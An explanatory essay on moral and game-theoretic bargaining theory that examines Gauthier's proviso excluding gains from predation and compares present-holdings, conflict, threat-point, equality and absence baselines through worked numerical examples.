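# Excluding gains from predation when setting a fair bargaining baseline

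## What a bargaining baseline is and why predation matters to it

When two parties bargain, the terms depend partly on what each would have without a deal. That fallback is the baseline. A seller with a second buyer waiting has a better baseline than a seller without one, and usually gets a better price. Game theorists call the baseline the disagreement point; the philosopher David Gauthier calls it the initial bargaining position. The surplus is the total the parties can have by agreeing, minus the sum of their baselines.

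An arbitrator between two parties first needs a baseline, and if one party has robbed the other, the arbitrator must decide whether the stolen property counts toward it. A non-predation proviso excludes from the baseline whatever a party gained by making another party worse off, such as a field seized or a harvest stolen before the talks opened. The best-known such proviso is Gauthier's, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

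### A bargaining problem in numbers

The standard model of bargaining comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can collaborate in more than one way. He represented the possible agreements as a set of pairs of utilities, which are numbers measuring how strongly each person prefers an outcome. He used one more pair for the case of no cooperation and set both of its utilities to zero, so that every other utility is a gain over not cooperating.

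Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about disagreement by refusing. In his example, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate over the country's tariff on European goods. If the talks fail, the country keeps its present tariff and stays outside the Union. Neither side has to accept terms it likes less than this outcome.

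Nash proved that if a reasonable settlement must meet a few conditions, such as leaving no mutual gain unused and giving equal gains to parties in symmetrical positions, the two parties should pick the agreement with the largest product of their gains. Where they can pay each other in money, and each values money roughly in proportion to its amount, this means equal profit, with each party getting its own baseline plus half the surplus.

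Suppose two farmers, Ada and Ben, can earn 100 a year if they pool their land, and 40 each if they do not. Those 40s are their baselines. Pooling creates a surplus of 20, which they split equally, so each gets 50. Now suppose that before the talks Ben seizes a field from Ada that yields 20 a year. Ada's baseline falls to 20 and Ben's rises to 60. The surplus is still 20, but splitting it equally now gives Ada 30 and Ben 70. Ben keeps the full 20 he gained from the seizure, even though nobody cheated during the bargaining.

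The algebra is short. If the joint total is *T* and the baselines are *a* for Ada and *b* for Ben, Ada gets

*a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*T* + *a* − *b*)/2.

For a given total, only the difference between the baselines affects the terms. Ben's terms improve by half a unit for each unit he adds to his own baseline or takes off Ada's. Seizing the field does both at once, so his terms improve by the full 20.

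A different rule for dividing the surplus would not help Ada, because rules that divide gains above a baseline don't correct for how that baseline arose. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) proposes a rule based on each party's range, which runs from its baseline to the most it could get while the others still receive their baselines. A party's concession is the share of that range it gives up, and rational bargainers choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. After the raid, Ada's range runs from 20 to 40 and Ben's from 60 to 80. Each concedes half, so Ada again gets 30 and Ben 70.

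Nash ruled out predation by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. In his example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. Bill values the pen at 10 and Jack values it at 1, so Bill would have a motive to grab it, but the model doesn't include that option. Once grabbing is possible, "what each would have without an agreement" could mean what each would hold after a fight, what each could credibly threaten, or what each would have if neither had preyed on the other.

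### Contractarianism

In commerce, one might accept that the stronger party does better, but the baseline became a problem for philosophers because some of them use bargaining to explain what morality is. Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those that self-interested agents would accept for mutual benefit.

In *Contractarianism* (2020), the philosopher Michael Moehler traces the idea to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon presents it to Socrates as the common opinion. On this view, people would most like to do wrong without being punished, and they most fear suffering wrong with no means of redress. Since few are strong enough to count on the first, they settle for a compromise in which everyone gives up preying on everyone else. Glaucon adds that anyone with a ring of invisibility would drop the compromise at once. Thomas Hobbes gave the view its modern form in 1651, claiming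 that people are roughly equal in strength because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by banding together. This equality is a supposed fact about bodies and weapons and has no moral weight of its own, but it gives everyone a reason to come to terms.

Contractualism is a different view from contractarianism. It descends from Immanuel Kant, and its best-known modern defender is John Rawls. Its parties want to justify their conduct to one another because, before they agree on anything, they already respect one another as free and equal persons. David Hume's theory differs from contractarianism too, because he thought people were mainly self-interested but also benevolent, and capable of growing attached to the conventions they live under. The contractarian relies on neither equal respect nor benevolence, and Gauthier assumes that his bargainers take no interest in one another's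 interests. This assumption helps protect people from accepting worse terms out of affection for the other party, a danger Gauthier describes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*.

None of this requires an actual agreement. As Gauthier put it in 1979, the question is "Would we agree?" rather than "Did we agree?". But a hypothetical agreement still needs a starting point, and contractarians have difficulty choosing one. Rawls can build fairness into the starting point because he assumes moral equality, but a contractarian who did the same would be assuming some of the morality that the agreement is supposed to produce. With no restriction on the starting point, however, the result may be what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". Starting from people's actual holdings doesn't solve the problem either. Hubin and Lambeth (1988),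 in *Providing for Rights*, observe that earlier predation may make it rational to accept an agreement that hardly anyone would call just. For example, Ada would have 20 without an agreement, so it is rational for her to accept one that gives her 30.

### Gauthier's project

Gauthier (1932–2023), a Canadian philosopher who taught at Toronto and Pittsburgh, wanted to derive morality as a "rational constraint from the non-moral premisses of rational choice". He started from situations in which people who each do the best for themselves all end up worse off than they need be. For example, several factories each find it cheapest to release their waste into the air, though all of them might gain if none did. An agreement to stop would help, but each factory would do best by breaking it while the others kept it. Gauthier argues that a rational person will adopt a standing disposition to keep mutually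 beneficial agreements, but only with others who share that disposition. He calls such a person a constrained maximizer. People who take every advantage lose the chance to cooperate with anyone who can see what they are like. On this account, morality is the set of constraints that constrained maximizers would agree on and keep, and no one has to care about morality beforehand. Many commentators have doubted that self-interest favours the disposition.

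*Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek, 1994) divides the theory into three questions: how rational bargainers would divide the fruits of cooperation, whether it is rational to keep the bargain afterwards, and from what initial position a fair and sustainable bargain starts. The proviso is Gauthier's answer to the third, but it depends heavily on the second. He excludes the proceeds of robbery because the victim would not willingly keep a bargain based on them, not because robbery is wrong. If you seize what I have produced and then propose a deal, he writes in a passage reproduced in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply". Ada may well sign for 30 and go on farming, but on Gauthier's view she has no reason to keep her side when Ben is not looking, and Ben must go on paying for guards.

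In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the justification of morality as a bargaining problem and instead described rational cooperators as people who look for outcomes that waste no possible benefit. His revised rule still needs a baseline, because it measures each party's gain from a minimum, which is what the party would have without any of the benefits of cooperation.

### From Locke's proviso to Gauthier's

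Gauthier calls his rule the Lockean proviso, after a condition in John Locke's account of property. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke argued that people own their labour, and that someone who mixes labour with a thing in the common stock of nature makes it his property. This holds "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". A man who gathers acorns in a large wood owns them, but the argument would not cover him if he gathered the last ones.

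Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, took the condition to mean that acquisition must not make other people worse off. On his reading, a process that would normally give someone permanent property in an unowned thing fails to do so if it worsens the position of others who can no longer use the thing. He did not count latecomers as worse off merely because less is left to claim. The condition also governs only how people come to own things, so it does not cover most other ways one person can live at another's expense.

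Gauthier applied the idea of not worsening others to everything people do to one another before they have an agreement. He wanted a rule against freeloading and parasitism in general, not only where property is involved. This wider scope forced him to relax the rule, because in some situations somebody is going to lose and the only question is who. A flat ban on worsening others would then require people to sacrifice themselves. Gauthier's (1986) proviso therefore prohibits taking advantage, which roughly means bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's.

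He also reversed Locke's order of argument. Locke began with each person's right to his own body and labour, which he defended on theological grounds. Gauthier assumes no rights at the start and tries to derive all of them from the proviso, including the right to one's own body. Each person's rightful starting point in the bargain is then whatever they hold without having taken advantage of the other bargainers. In the farmers' case, this returns the field to Ada before anything is divided, provided she acquired it without taking advantage of Ben.

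### Two objections and the party that can take first

One criticism of the proviso is that it is arbitrary. Gauthier borrows an imaginary world from the economist James Buchanan, in which a scarce good falls from the sky onto each of two people, and he treats the portion that lands on each person as theirs to keep. Torek asks why it should matter, rationally or morally, that one portion lands on me and another on you. If it doesn't matter, then a baseline that protects each person's portion rests either on luck or on a moral judgment that Gauthier has not acknowledged.

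Other critics grant that the rule is attractive but deny that self-interest supports it. A party with a poor baseline still gains from any deal that leaves it better off than that baseline, so it seems to have reason to accept such a deal and keep to it. The party that gained from predation has an obvious reason to want those gains counted in its baseline.

A party may also be so strong that it has no need to bargain. Gauthier himself raised this case in 1979 with a story about two islands. The Purple People have built a just and prosperous society, while the Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. The Purples discover the Greens and could wipe them out with no risk of serious retaliation. One Purple faction proposes to take both peoples' present holdings as the baseline and look for mutually beneficial exchanges. Another faction, the Hobbists, replies that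 this mistakes the existing situation for the outcome of no agreement. Without an agreement, the Purples' best course, whatever the Greens do, is to eliminate them and take their island, so there is nothing to bargain about.

Gauthier thought the Hobbists were wrong, but said he needed "something akin to" Nozick's proviso to show it. He had not yet derived the proviso from rational choice, and he left it in what he called the realm of speculation. Seven years later, in *Morals by Agreement*, he argued that rational persons would accept the proviso, and that cooperation without it tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history and unequal technology. But on his account, as Torek reports it, utility-maximizers have reason to accept the proviso only insofar as they expect beneficial cooperation with the people it protects, and the Hobbists expect none.

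## Choosing a baseline: five candidates and what each yields

Most cases are messier than Ada's, where there was one field and one seizure, so returning the field looks like the obvious remedy. Two sides may have raided each other for years, or neither may have attacked yet, though one plainly could. Writers on bargaining have proposed at least five baselines for such cases: what each party holds now, what each would hold after a fight, what each would have if the parties carried out their threats, equal starting points, and what each would have if the other weren't there.

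The five baselines are easy to compare using an example adapted from the philosopher Paul Viminitz (2016), who uses it to argue that force should count. A producer working alone makes 4 units of food a year, and a fighter working alone makes 2. Together they make 10. If the fighter kills the producer, the producer has 0 and the fighter has 1.

The raid in what follows, with its figures, is an addition to Viminitz's example. Suppose the fighter can plunder the producer's stores, which leaves her with 2 and him with 2.5. The raid pays him half a unit even if the two never make a deal. Killing her costs him a unit, so he has no reason to do it for its own sake, but he might threaten it to get better terms. With an equal split of the surplus, the candidates give these results:

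| Baseline | Producer's baseline | Fighter's baseline | Surplus | Producer gets | Fighter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings, no raid so far | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Present holdings, after a raid | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| Conflict | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| Threat point (killing) | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Equality | any equal pair | any equal pair | varies | 5 | 5 |
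| Absence of the other party | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The producer gets 6 under the absence baseline and 4.5 under the killing-threat baseline, although in both cases she does the same work and nobody is killed.

### Why the division rule makes no difference here

Nash's rule leads to an equal split of the surplus here, as it did for Ada and Ben, so the split is not just an assumption. With baselines of 4 and 2, each side gains 2, giving 6 and 4.

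Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, which Binmore's *Gauthier and Nash* (1988) sets out alongside Nash's. Each party's best case is the most it could get while the other still receives its baseline, which is 8 for the producer and 6 for the fighter. The parties settle where a straight line from the baselines (4, 2) to these best cases (8, 6) meets the limit of what they can jointly have. The producer again gets 6 and the fighter 4.

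Gauthier's rule, which makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, gives the same result when there are only two parties. The producer claims 8 and the fighter claims 6. Their claims exceed the available 10 by 4, so each gives up 2, which is half the distance between their claim and their baseline.

The three rules agree because any unit of food can go to either party, so each party could gain the whole surplus. They give different results when something limits how much one party can take. Suppose the fighter had no use for more than 5 units. Nash's rule would still give the fighter 4 units and the other party 6, since one of his conditions is that removing options nobody was going to choose shouldn't change the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give the fighter only about 3.7, because it takes into account the most each party could gain, and the limit lowers that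 amount for the fighter.

Binmore prefers Nash's rule as a prediction of what self-interested people would do. His main evidence is a model in which two parties take turns making offers and lose by delay. As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's. The model also shows that the equal split assumes both sides are equally patient. If the producer discounted the future at twice the fighter's rate, the fighter would take two-thirds of the surplus, and the absence baseline would yield about 5.3 for the producer and 4.7 for the fighter. With equal patience and freely divisible food, however, all the variation in the table comes from the baselines.

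### Present holdings

The simplest baseline to compute is what each party has when talks begin. An arbitrator can count it without speculating about fights that never happened. It also suits anyone seeking an agreement that people might actually sign. In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) writes, "We start from here, from where we are," rather than from an idealized world whose inhabitants had a different history.

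Game theory gives this approach some support. Binmore describes a firm that managers and workers run inefficiently while they bargain over how to share the gains from running it better. If the talks stall, the firm carries on as before. He argues that it would therefore be wrong to use the firm's collapse as the baseline for measuring gains, unless one side could commit itself to causing it.

The baseline can be what the parties get while they are still arguing or what they would get if one of them left for good. Labour economists have traditionally used the second in wage negotiations. In the model of alternating offers, the parties instead split their gains over what they get while arguing, which in a wage dispute means what they get during the strike. In that model, the option of leaving affects the agreement only if it is better for a party than the terms that party would get anyway.

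This distinction makes a large difference for the producer and the fighter. Suppose they live in peace during the talks, and he would raid her only if the talks broke down for good. Walking out would then be worth 2.5 to him, but the agreement already gives him 4, so his ability to raid doesn't improve his terms. If he can keep raiding during the talks, she gets 2 and he gets 2.5 until they agree, and the agreement gives him 5.25. Using this baseline therefore requires knowing what the parties can do to each other during a delay.

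Using current holdings as the baseline counts the gains from past raids in full. Worse, it gives the fighter a stronger reason to raid if he expects an arbitrator to use it. The raid is worth 0.5 to him if no deal will follow, but 1.25 if one will, because he then gets 5.25 rather than the 4 he would get without raiding.

Buchanan himself doesn't think that present holdings can serve as a baseline on their own for long. Lemieux explains in *Lessons and Challenges in The Limits of Liberty* that people in Buchanan's theory keep comparing what they have with what they could expect if order broke down and everyone bargained afresh. If holdings drift too far from those expectations, people may demand new terms. To know what people would expect, one has to work out how the conflict would go if order broke down.

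### The conflict baseline

Buchanan calls the outcome of such a fight the natural distribution. He begins with two people in the world that Gauthier later borrowed, where there is no law and a scarce good falls from the sky. Each can try to take the other's share and must guard his own, by strength, stealth or persuasion, all of which take effort. Each adds effort until the burden of a little more would equal the gain. Once both reach that point, neither can do better by changing his own behaviour alone. Their holdings at that point are the natural distribution, which may differ greatly from how the good originally fell.

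He later adds production. At the start, one man puts in six units of effort and gets ten bananas, while the other puts in five and gets twelve. Neither attacks the other or guards his store, but this peace can't last because each would gain by raiding a neighbour who stayed peaceful. They arm step by step until neither has reason to arm further.

Nobody has agreed to anything at this stage, so there are no property rights in Buchanan's sense. But each man can predict fairly well what he will end up with. Buchanan thinks people need this predictability before they can make contracts, because until then it isn't settled what each has to bargain with.

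The first contract is an agreement to disarm. Both sides are wasting effort on attack and defence, so both can gain by cutting back, however unequal they are. In Buchanan's illustration, the natural distribution is worth 9 to the stronger party and 2 to the weaker, and mutual respect for an agreed set of rights is worth 19 and 7. The gains are therefore unequal, at 10 and 5, and Buchanan leaves the exact terms to bargaining skill and other factors. The agreement is fragile because each party would do even better by cheating while the other complied, with the stronger getting 22 and the weaker 11. Rights therefore need an enforcer, especially in large groups, where one person's cheating is less likely to bring the arrangement down.

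Buchanan separates disarmament from the ordinary trade that follows it, and the example can follow the same two stages. If the conflict settles at the raid, the producer has 2 and the fighter has 2.5. Working separately in peace, she would make 4 and he would make 2, so the conflict wastes 1.5. If they disarm and split that 1.5 equally, she gets 2.75 and he gets 3.25, which means she pays him a tribute of 1.25 to leave her alone. Working together then adds another 4, which they also split equally, leaving her with 4.75 and him with 5.25. The tribute accounts for the whole difference from the absence baseline.

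Lemieux makes the same point more bluntly, writing that the "Rambos", who are better at predation than production, might have to be bought off before they consent. He recalls that when he read the book in about 1984, it disturbed him as a libertarian that this reasoning could justify a welfare state as a payment to prevent theft. But he finds the logic hard to fault within Buchanan's framework.

The advantage of the conflict baseline is that it requires no moral assumptions. Buchanan wants to show how law could emerge among people who differ in strength, talent and circumstances. He thinks theories that start by assuming equality are easy to refute, because there is no guarantee that people are equal. He also doesn't assume that people are purely selfish. If the strong have some regard for others, they will take less, and the natural distribution will be less unequal.

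Buchanan treats the fight as settling before the bargaining begins, but people who expect to bargain will fight differently. Suppose the fighter could carry out a harsher raid that left the producer with 1.5 and himself with 2.3. If no deal were possible, he would choose the milder raid, which gives him 2.5. If the two will then split the gains from a deal equally, the harsher raid gets him 5.4 in the end instead of 5.25, so he would accept a slightly smaller gain from the raid in order to hurt her more. He would then be raiding partly to influence the terms of the deal.

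### The threat point

In 1953, Nash dropped his earlier assumption that neither party could affect the other without consent. In his new model, each party first commits to a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. The payoffs from the two threats are the threat point, which is the baseline for bargaining. The economist John Harsanyi adopted the same baseline.

Where the parties can freely transfer what they gain, the formula from Ada and Ben's case applies, with threat payoffs in place of holdings:

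share = ½ × (total + own threat payoff − other's threat payoff).

If the fighter threatens to kill the producer, he gets half of (10 + 1 − 0), or 5.5.

He can also use the formula to choose his threat. His own payoff from the threat matters no more than hers, so he should choose the threat that makes his payoff minus hers as large as possible. This gap is −2 if he leaves her alone (he has 2 and she has 4), +0.5 if he raids her, and +1 if he kills her. Killing is therefore his best threat, even though carrying it out would leave him worse off than either of the other two. The producer should try to narrow the gap. If she could ensure that he died too whenever he killed her, the gap from killing would fall to 0 and the raid would become his best threat.

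Whether anyone should believe a threat that would hurt its maker so much is a separate problem. If the parties can bind themselves, there is a good case that the threat point is the right prediction. But Binmore defends Nash's solution only as a prediction of what self-interested optimizers would do under ideal conditions, and says it has no merit as an ethical concept.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used threats to work out a fair division in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. They live on either side of a thin wall and have the same hour free every evening. Each would most like to play while the other is quiet, but Luke would rather neither of them played than both, while Matthew would rather both did. Matthew can threaten to play every evening, since the din would bother him less than it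 would bother Luke.

Braithwaite built this advantage into his baseline and gave Matthew a little over three evenings in five. Nash's division rule, with both men playing at once as the baseline, gives him more than nine in ten. A defender of Braithwaite could say that Matthew has no reason to negotiate if the result doesn't reflect his position. But his advantage comes entirely from minding the noise less, and it's hard to see why that should give him more evenings.

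In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made this complaint by changing the instruments in Braithwaite's example. Suppose Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke plays violin sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to drum as often as he liked. Rawls had this kind of result in mind when he complained about threat advantage. He thought something had clearly gone wrong, and he blamed the baseline, because Braithwaite had no morally acceptable account of the situation from which the two men should start.

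### Equality

Rawls keeps the parties from pressing an advantage by having them choose principles in the original position, where they don't know their own strength, talents or place in society. A party who doesn't know whether she will be the producer or the fighter can't hold out for terms that favour either. Rawls takes an equal distribution as the benchmark and allows departures from it when they benefit the people who end up with least.

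Any equal pair of baselines, whether 0 and 0 or 3 and 3, gives the producer and the fighter 5 each. Rawls's concern for whoever has least leads to the same division when the total is fixed at 10, since any other split leaves somebody with less than 5. If the producer would grow more food for a larger share, Rawls could accept an unequal split that also gave the fighter more food.

Equality has the advantage that no one profits from being dangerous. The fighter gets 5 whether or not he can raid or kill. But the producer doesn't profit from being productive either, apart from any incentive she needs. Binmore notes that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi, in his theory of impartial choice, refers to an original state of nature, so neither theory requires that each person do at least as well as he would without an agreement.

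In the example this does no harm, since 5 is more than either party makes alone. Suppose instead that the producer made 7 alone, the fighter made 1, and they still made 10 together. Equality would give her 5, so she would be better off refusing. The absence baseline would give her 8 and him 2. Someone who already accepts that the two are owed equal shares may tell the producer that she ought to agree anyway. A contractarian can't, because the producer's own advantage is supposed to be what gives her a reason to agree.

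Equality also requires deciding what to equalize. The same amount of food may benefit some people more than others, and comparing those benefits requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Nash's rule needs no such scale, because multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change which agreement has the largest product of gains.

### The absence of the other party

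The last candidate gives each party what it would have had if the other had not been there. The producer would have made 4 and the fighter 2. An agreement then divides only what they add by working together. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, likewise describes the surplus in Gauthier's theory as the benefit of cooperation over what people might have produced by their own efforts without interacting.

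The fighter would have 2 if the producer had never been there, but only 1 if he killed her. The absence baseline gives him 2, because it leaves out both what he could take from her and what he would lose by hurting her. He can't improve his terms by getting better at raiding, and she doesn't need to spend anything on guards to protect hers. Both can still improve their terms by becoming more productive on their own, which is the main attraction for someone who wants the baseline to reward production and not force.

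Gauthier reaches these figures by ruling out all advantage-taking, and he rejects Buchanan's and Harsanyi's baselines by name. He objects to the conflict baseline partly on grounds of fairness. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes him as holding that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". In the example, the conflict baseline carries the fighter's raid into the final terms as the tribute of 1.25.

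Gauthier's remaining objection is about compliance, since the producer has little reason to keep paying the tribute once the fighter has disarmed. He adds that the ideologies, entrenched history and unequal technology that sustain such arrangements undermine the equal rationality of persons on which an impartial morality depends.

Buchanan and Gauthier therefore also disagree about where rights come from. For Buchanan, people acquire rights by making the disarmament contract. Lehning points out that in Gauthier's theory, rights are the basis of the agreement, not its object. The producer is entitled to her 4 units before bargaining begins, so the fighter can't demand anything in return for recognizing that.

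Gauthier has a shorter argument against the threat point. In a passage Binmore quotes, he says that two bargainers can't credibly make their most effective threats if they wouldn't actually choose them, so the threats "prove to be idle". Binmore replies that what rational people agree on always depends on what would happen if they disagreed, even though it never happens. Binmore seems right that a threat can still matter when nobody carries it out. But that leaves open whether the fighter would really kill the producer when that would leave him worse off.

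Binmore also doubts that one can select a baseline at all. He finds Gauthier's criteria easy to understand, given what Gauthier wants from them, but says that the arguments for them have "an ad hoc flavor". In his view, a theory should describe the parties' circumstances fully enough to make the starting point inevitable. That is a fair demand on a theory that predicts how people will bargain, but an arbitrator has to choose a baseline even when the facts would support several.

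The absence baseline can also be unusable. Without a neighbour, Luke would play the piano in peace every evening, and Matthew would play his trumpet. No timetable can give both men that much, so their baselines add up to more than they can jointly have, and there is no surplus to divide. The producer and the fighter avoid this problem only because neither interferes with the other just by being present.

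## Applying Gauthier's test, from single actions to rights

The absence baseline gives each party a single figure, but an arbitrator more often starts with a list of things the parties did to each other and must decide which to undo. Gauthier's proviso applies to such actions one at a time. Gauthier also uses it to work out what each party may bring to the bargain, beginning with their own bodies and ending with land.

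### The two comparisons

Gauthier's test applies to a single action and the two people it affects, the agent and one other party. The action fails the test if the other party is worse off than she would have been without the agent there, and the agent is better off than he would have been without her there.

Hubin and Lambeth explain why each party needs a separate comparison. Gauthier can measure the harm I do you by imagining a world without me, but it makes no sense to ask how well I would be doing in that world. To measure my gain, he imagines a world without you instead. "Better" and "worse" refer to expected utility, which units of food represent here.

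The fighter's raid fails the test because it leaves the producer worse off, with 2 instead of the 4 she would have without him, and leaves him better off, with 2.5 instead of the 2 he would have without her.

The result of the test depends on how broadly the action is defined. If the two make a deal after the raid, both end up with more than they would have had alone, so an arbitrator who tested the raid and the deal together would find nothing wrong. The arbitrator therefore has to test the raid separately. This fits Gauthier's purpose, which is to settle where the bargaining starts before anyone counts the gains from it.

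The test covers harming people but not failing to help them. Suppose the producer's harvest fails and the fighter, who has food to spare, gives her none. She would have gone just as hungry if he had never existed, so he has failed to better her situation but has not worsened it. Lehning treats this distinction as essential to the proviso, which prohibits only worsening.

The comparison needs some care when people hold official posts. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, gives the example of a tax inspector who is away from his desk whenever a certain taxpayer calls. His absence is what harms the taxpayer, so imagining him absent can't show whether he has harmed her. She needs whoever is in charge of her file, not him in particular, so a sensible comparison would put another inspector at the desk.

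### Harm with and without gain

Gauthier words the proviso in two ways in *Morals by Agreement*. On page 203, he forbids "worsening the situation of others" unless this is "necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". On page 205, he forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". These can be called the harm rule and the advantage rule. Gauthier seems to think they are the same. In the passage Lehning quotes from page 205, Gauthier repeats the harm rule in slightly different words and then introduces the advantage rule with "Or, we may conveniently say".

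The raid breaks both the harm rule and the advantage rule, but killing the producer breaks only the harm rule. By killing her, the fighter loses a unit he could have kept by leaving her alone. The killing breaks the harm rule because it isn't necessary to protect his position. It doesn't break the advantage rule because it leaves him worse off than he would be without her.

The rules can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the producer's flocks drive off the game the fighter hunts, so that he makes only 1 instead of the 2 he would make without her. His only way of getting back to at least 2 is a raid, which would bring him to 2.5. The harm rule lets him raid, because otherwise he would be worse off than without her. The advantage rule doesn't, because he would end up better off than without her and she would end up worse off than without him.

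| What the fighter does | Producer ends with (4 without him) | Fighter ends with (2 without her) | Harm rule | Advantage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raids her stores | 2 | 2.5 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kills her | 0 | 1 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Raids her stores after her flocks have cut his yield to 1 | 2 | 2.5 | Allowed | Forbidden |

Hubin and Lambeth point out in a note on this last kind of case that the exception for necessity permits actions that fit Gauthier's own description of freeloading and parasitism. Gauthier does limit the exception. In Uzan-Milofsky's account of Gauthier's ranking of options, a person should first look for a way to hold his own position that worsens nobody else's. If there is none, he may hold his position while doing as little harm as he can. If he is bound to lose whatever he does, he may keep his loss small. A fighter who could get back to 2 with a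 smaller raid would therefore have to choose it.

Gauthier's example of two people who fish the same river shows that his test compares how someone fares with how he would fare if the other person were absent. The one upstream throws his waste into the water, and it kills many of the fish downstream. Hubin and Lambeth quote Gauthier's verdict, "you do not violate the proviso". Torek reports his reason: if this is the only way the two affect each other, the polluter is no better off than he would be if nobody lived downstream, because he would have thrown in the same waste and caught the same fish.

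This reason comes from the advantage rule. The harm rule might also acquit the polluter, but only if other ways of disposing of his waste would burden him. If carting it away would be a burden, he could say that he had to pollute to avoid being worse off for having a neighbour. But the harm rule would condemn him if he could bury it behind his hut with no trouble. Gauthier's reason for acquitting him holds in either case.

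Hubin and Lambeth conclude that the harm rule is misleading and that the advantage rule is perhaps Gauthier's clearest statement of the proviso. Gauthier's summary of the chapter supports this reading, since it defines taking advantage in the same terms. But on this reading, as Torek observes, the proviso allows someone to do great harm as long as he ends up no better off than he would be in the victim's absence. Gauthier is defining exploitation, and someone who ruins his neighbours without profiting from them is not exploiting them. So the fisherman and the killing don't prove that the rule is too weak, though many people would think the fisherman alone does.

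### From permitted actions to rights in one's body and one's crops

So far the test only sorts actions into those it forbids and those it doesn't. Hubin and Lambeth explain how Gauthier derives rights from it. Before there is any agreement, people may do whatever the proviso doesn't forbid, so a person has a liberty to use a thing whenever her use passes the test. She has an exclusive right to it if anyone else's use would also fail the test. Gauthier tries to establish such rights in four steps.

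Gauthier begins with bodies and abilities. If everyone else vanished, you would still have your own strength and skill, but not theirs. Using your own powers therefore passes the test, because you gain nothing from other people and don't deprive them of anything they would have had without you. Forcing the producer to plough your field fails it, because you gain something you would lack in her absence, and she loses a day she would have spent on her own land.

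This step depends on the premise that using another person's powers interferes with her own use of them. Hubin and Lambeth deny that this always holds, since someone might use a sleeping person's body without any loss she would notice. The premise is plainly true of forced labour, though. Gauthier adds that people identify with the capacities they can use directly, and that this gives each of them "a normative sense of self".

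The next step goes from labour to what it produces. Suppose you cultivate a plot of land, meaning to eat the crop. You rely on nobody, so you don't better yourself through interaction. Someone else may have wanted to farm the same plot, but Gauthier says that her loss is incidental to your benefit. If she then seizes the crop, she fails the test, because she gains from your work and leaves you worse off than you would have been without her.

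The proviso gives the grower less than outright ownership would. It doesn't forbid taking her grain if the taker compensates her enough to leave her no worse off. Gauthier calls this full compensation and distinguishes it from market compensation, which is what she could have got by selling. Suppose the grain is worth 4 to her and a hungry traveller would pay up to 7 for it. If she owned it outright, she could refuse to sell for less than 6. At this stage of the argument, the traveller may take it without asking, provided he leaves her something worth 4. If she had no use in mind for some of the grain, he owes her nothing for that part.

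### Costs imposed on trading partners

The fisherman's pollution, which passed the test earlier, fails at the third step. Once people expect to trade, Gauthier thinks they must pay for the costs they impose on one another. Torek explains in a note that the waste reduces the catch downstream, so the person living there needs to buy more fish, and the polluter has fish to sell. The polluter now profits from the damage he does, which he didn't when the two had no dealings.

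Uzan-Milofsky reports how Gauthier then assigns the costs. Suppose the waste destroys fish worth 3, and carting it away would cost 2. Since carting is cheaper, two sensible people would settle on it with or without the proviso. With the proviso, the polluter pays the 2. Without it, the person downstream has to pay him at least 2, and possibly nearly 3, to stop. If carting cost 5, he would go on polluting either way, but with the proviso he would owe her 3. In both cases, the proviso changes only who bears the cost. Uzan-Milofsky calls the result without the proviso a perfect illustration of a threat advantage. She also finds it surprising that people in a state of nature, each looking after himself, would consider which method is most efficient overall.

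The test applies much more widely because the parties are assumed to be prospective partners. Suppose the fighter burns half the producer's stores and takes nothing for himself, leaving them with 2 each. If they never deal with each other, the fire doesn't break the advantage rule, because he has exactly what he would have had without her. If they go on to cooperate and split the surplus equally, they get 5 each. Without the fire, he would have got 4 and she would have got 6, so he gains 1 by burning her stores.

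An arbitrator who follows Gauthier this far should therefore compensate for the damage as well as return the loot whenever the parties are going to deal with each other. This requirement still doesn't cover the killing, because it leaves nobody to deal with.

### Eve's enclosure

At this point in the argument, nobody has an exclusive right to a piece of land, or even to a sack of grain. Gauthier's last step is meant to establish such rights. He imagines several families living on an island they use in common. Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for her family alone. On his test, she has an exclusive right to that part if seeking exclusive use doesn't violate the proviso and interfering with her claim would.

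He argues that Eve need not harm anyone. If she knows that no one else will harvest what she sows, she can plan ahead, farm intensively, and live better on a small area. She also gives up her claim to the rest of the island, which leaves more for the others. They may also gain by trading with her.

Suppose five families share 100 acres that yield half a unit of food per acre under the old methods, and each family gets 10 units. Eve fences off 16 acres and grows 14 units on them. The other four families now share 84 acres, which yield 42 units, or 10.5 each. Everyone is better off than before. A neighbour who pulled down the fence and restored common use would put all five families back to 10, so any private benefit he hoped for would come at the others' expense.

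The premise about productivity is empirical. Torek mentions a difficulty that Samuel Freeman raised about it. Many of the benefits to Eve's neighbours lie in the future, so they have a reason to accept the fence only if they care about their future interests, which Gauthier's definition of rationality doesn't require. Still, it's plausible that people farm better when they can count on keeping the harvest.

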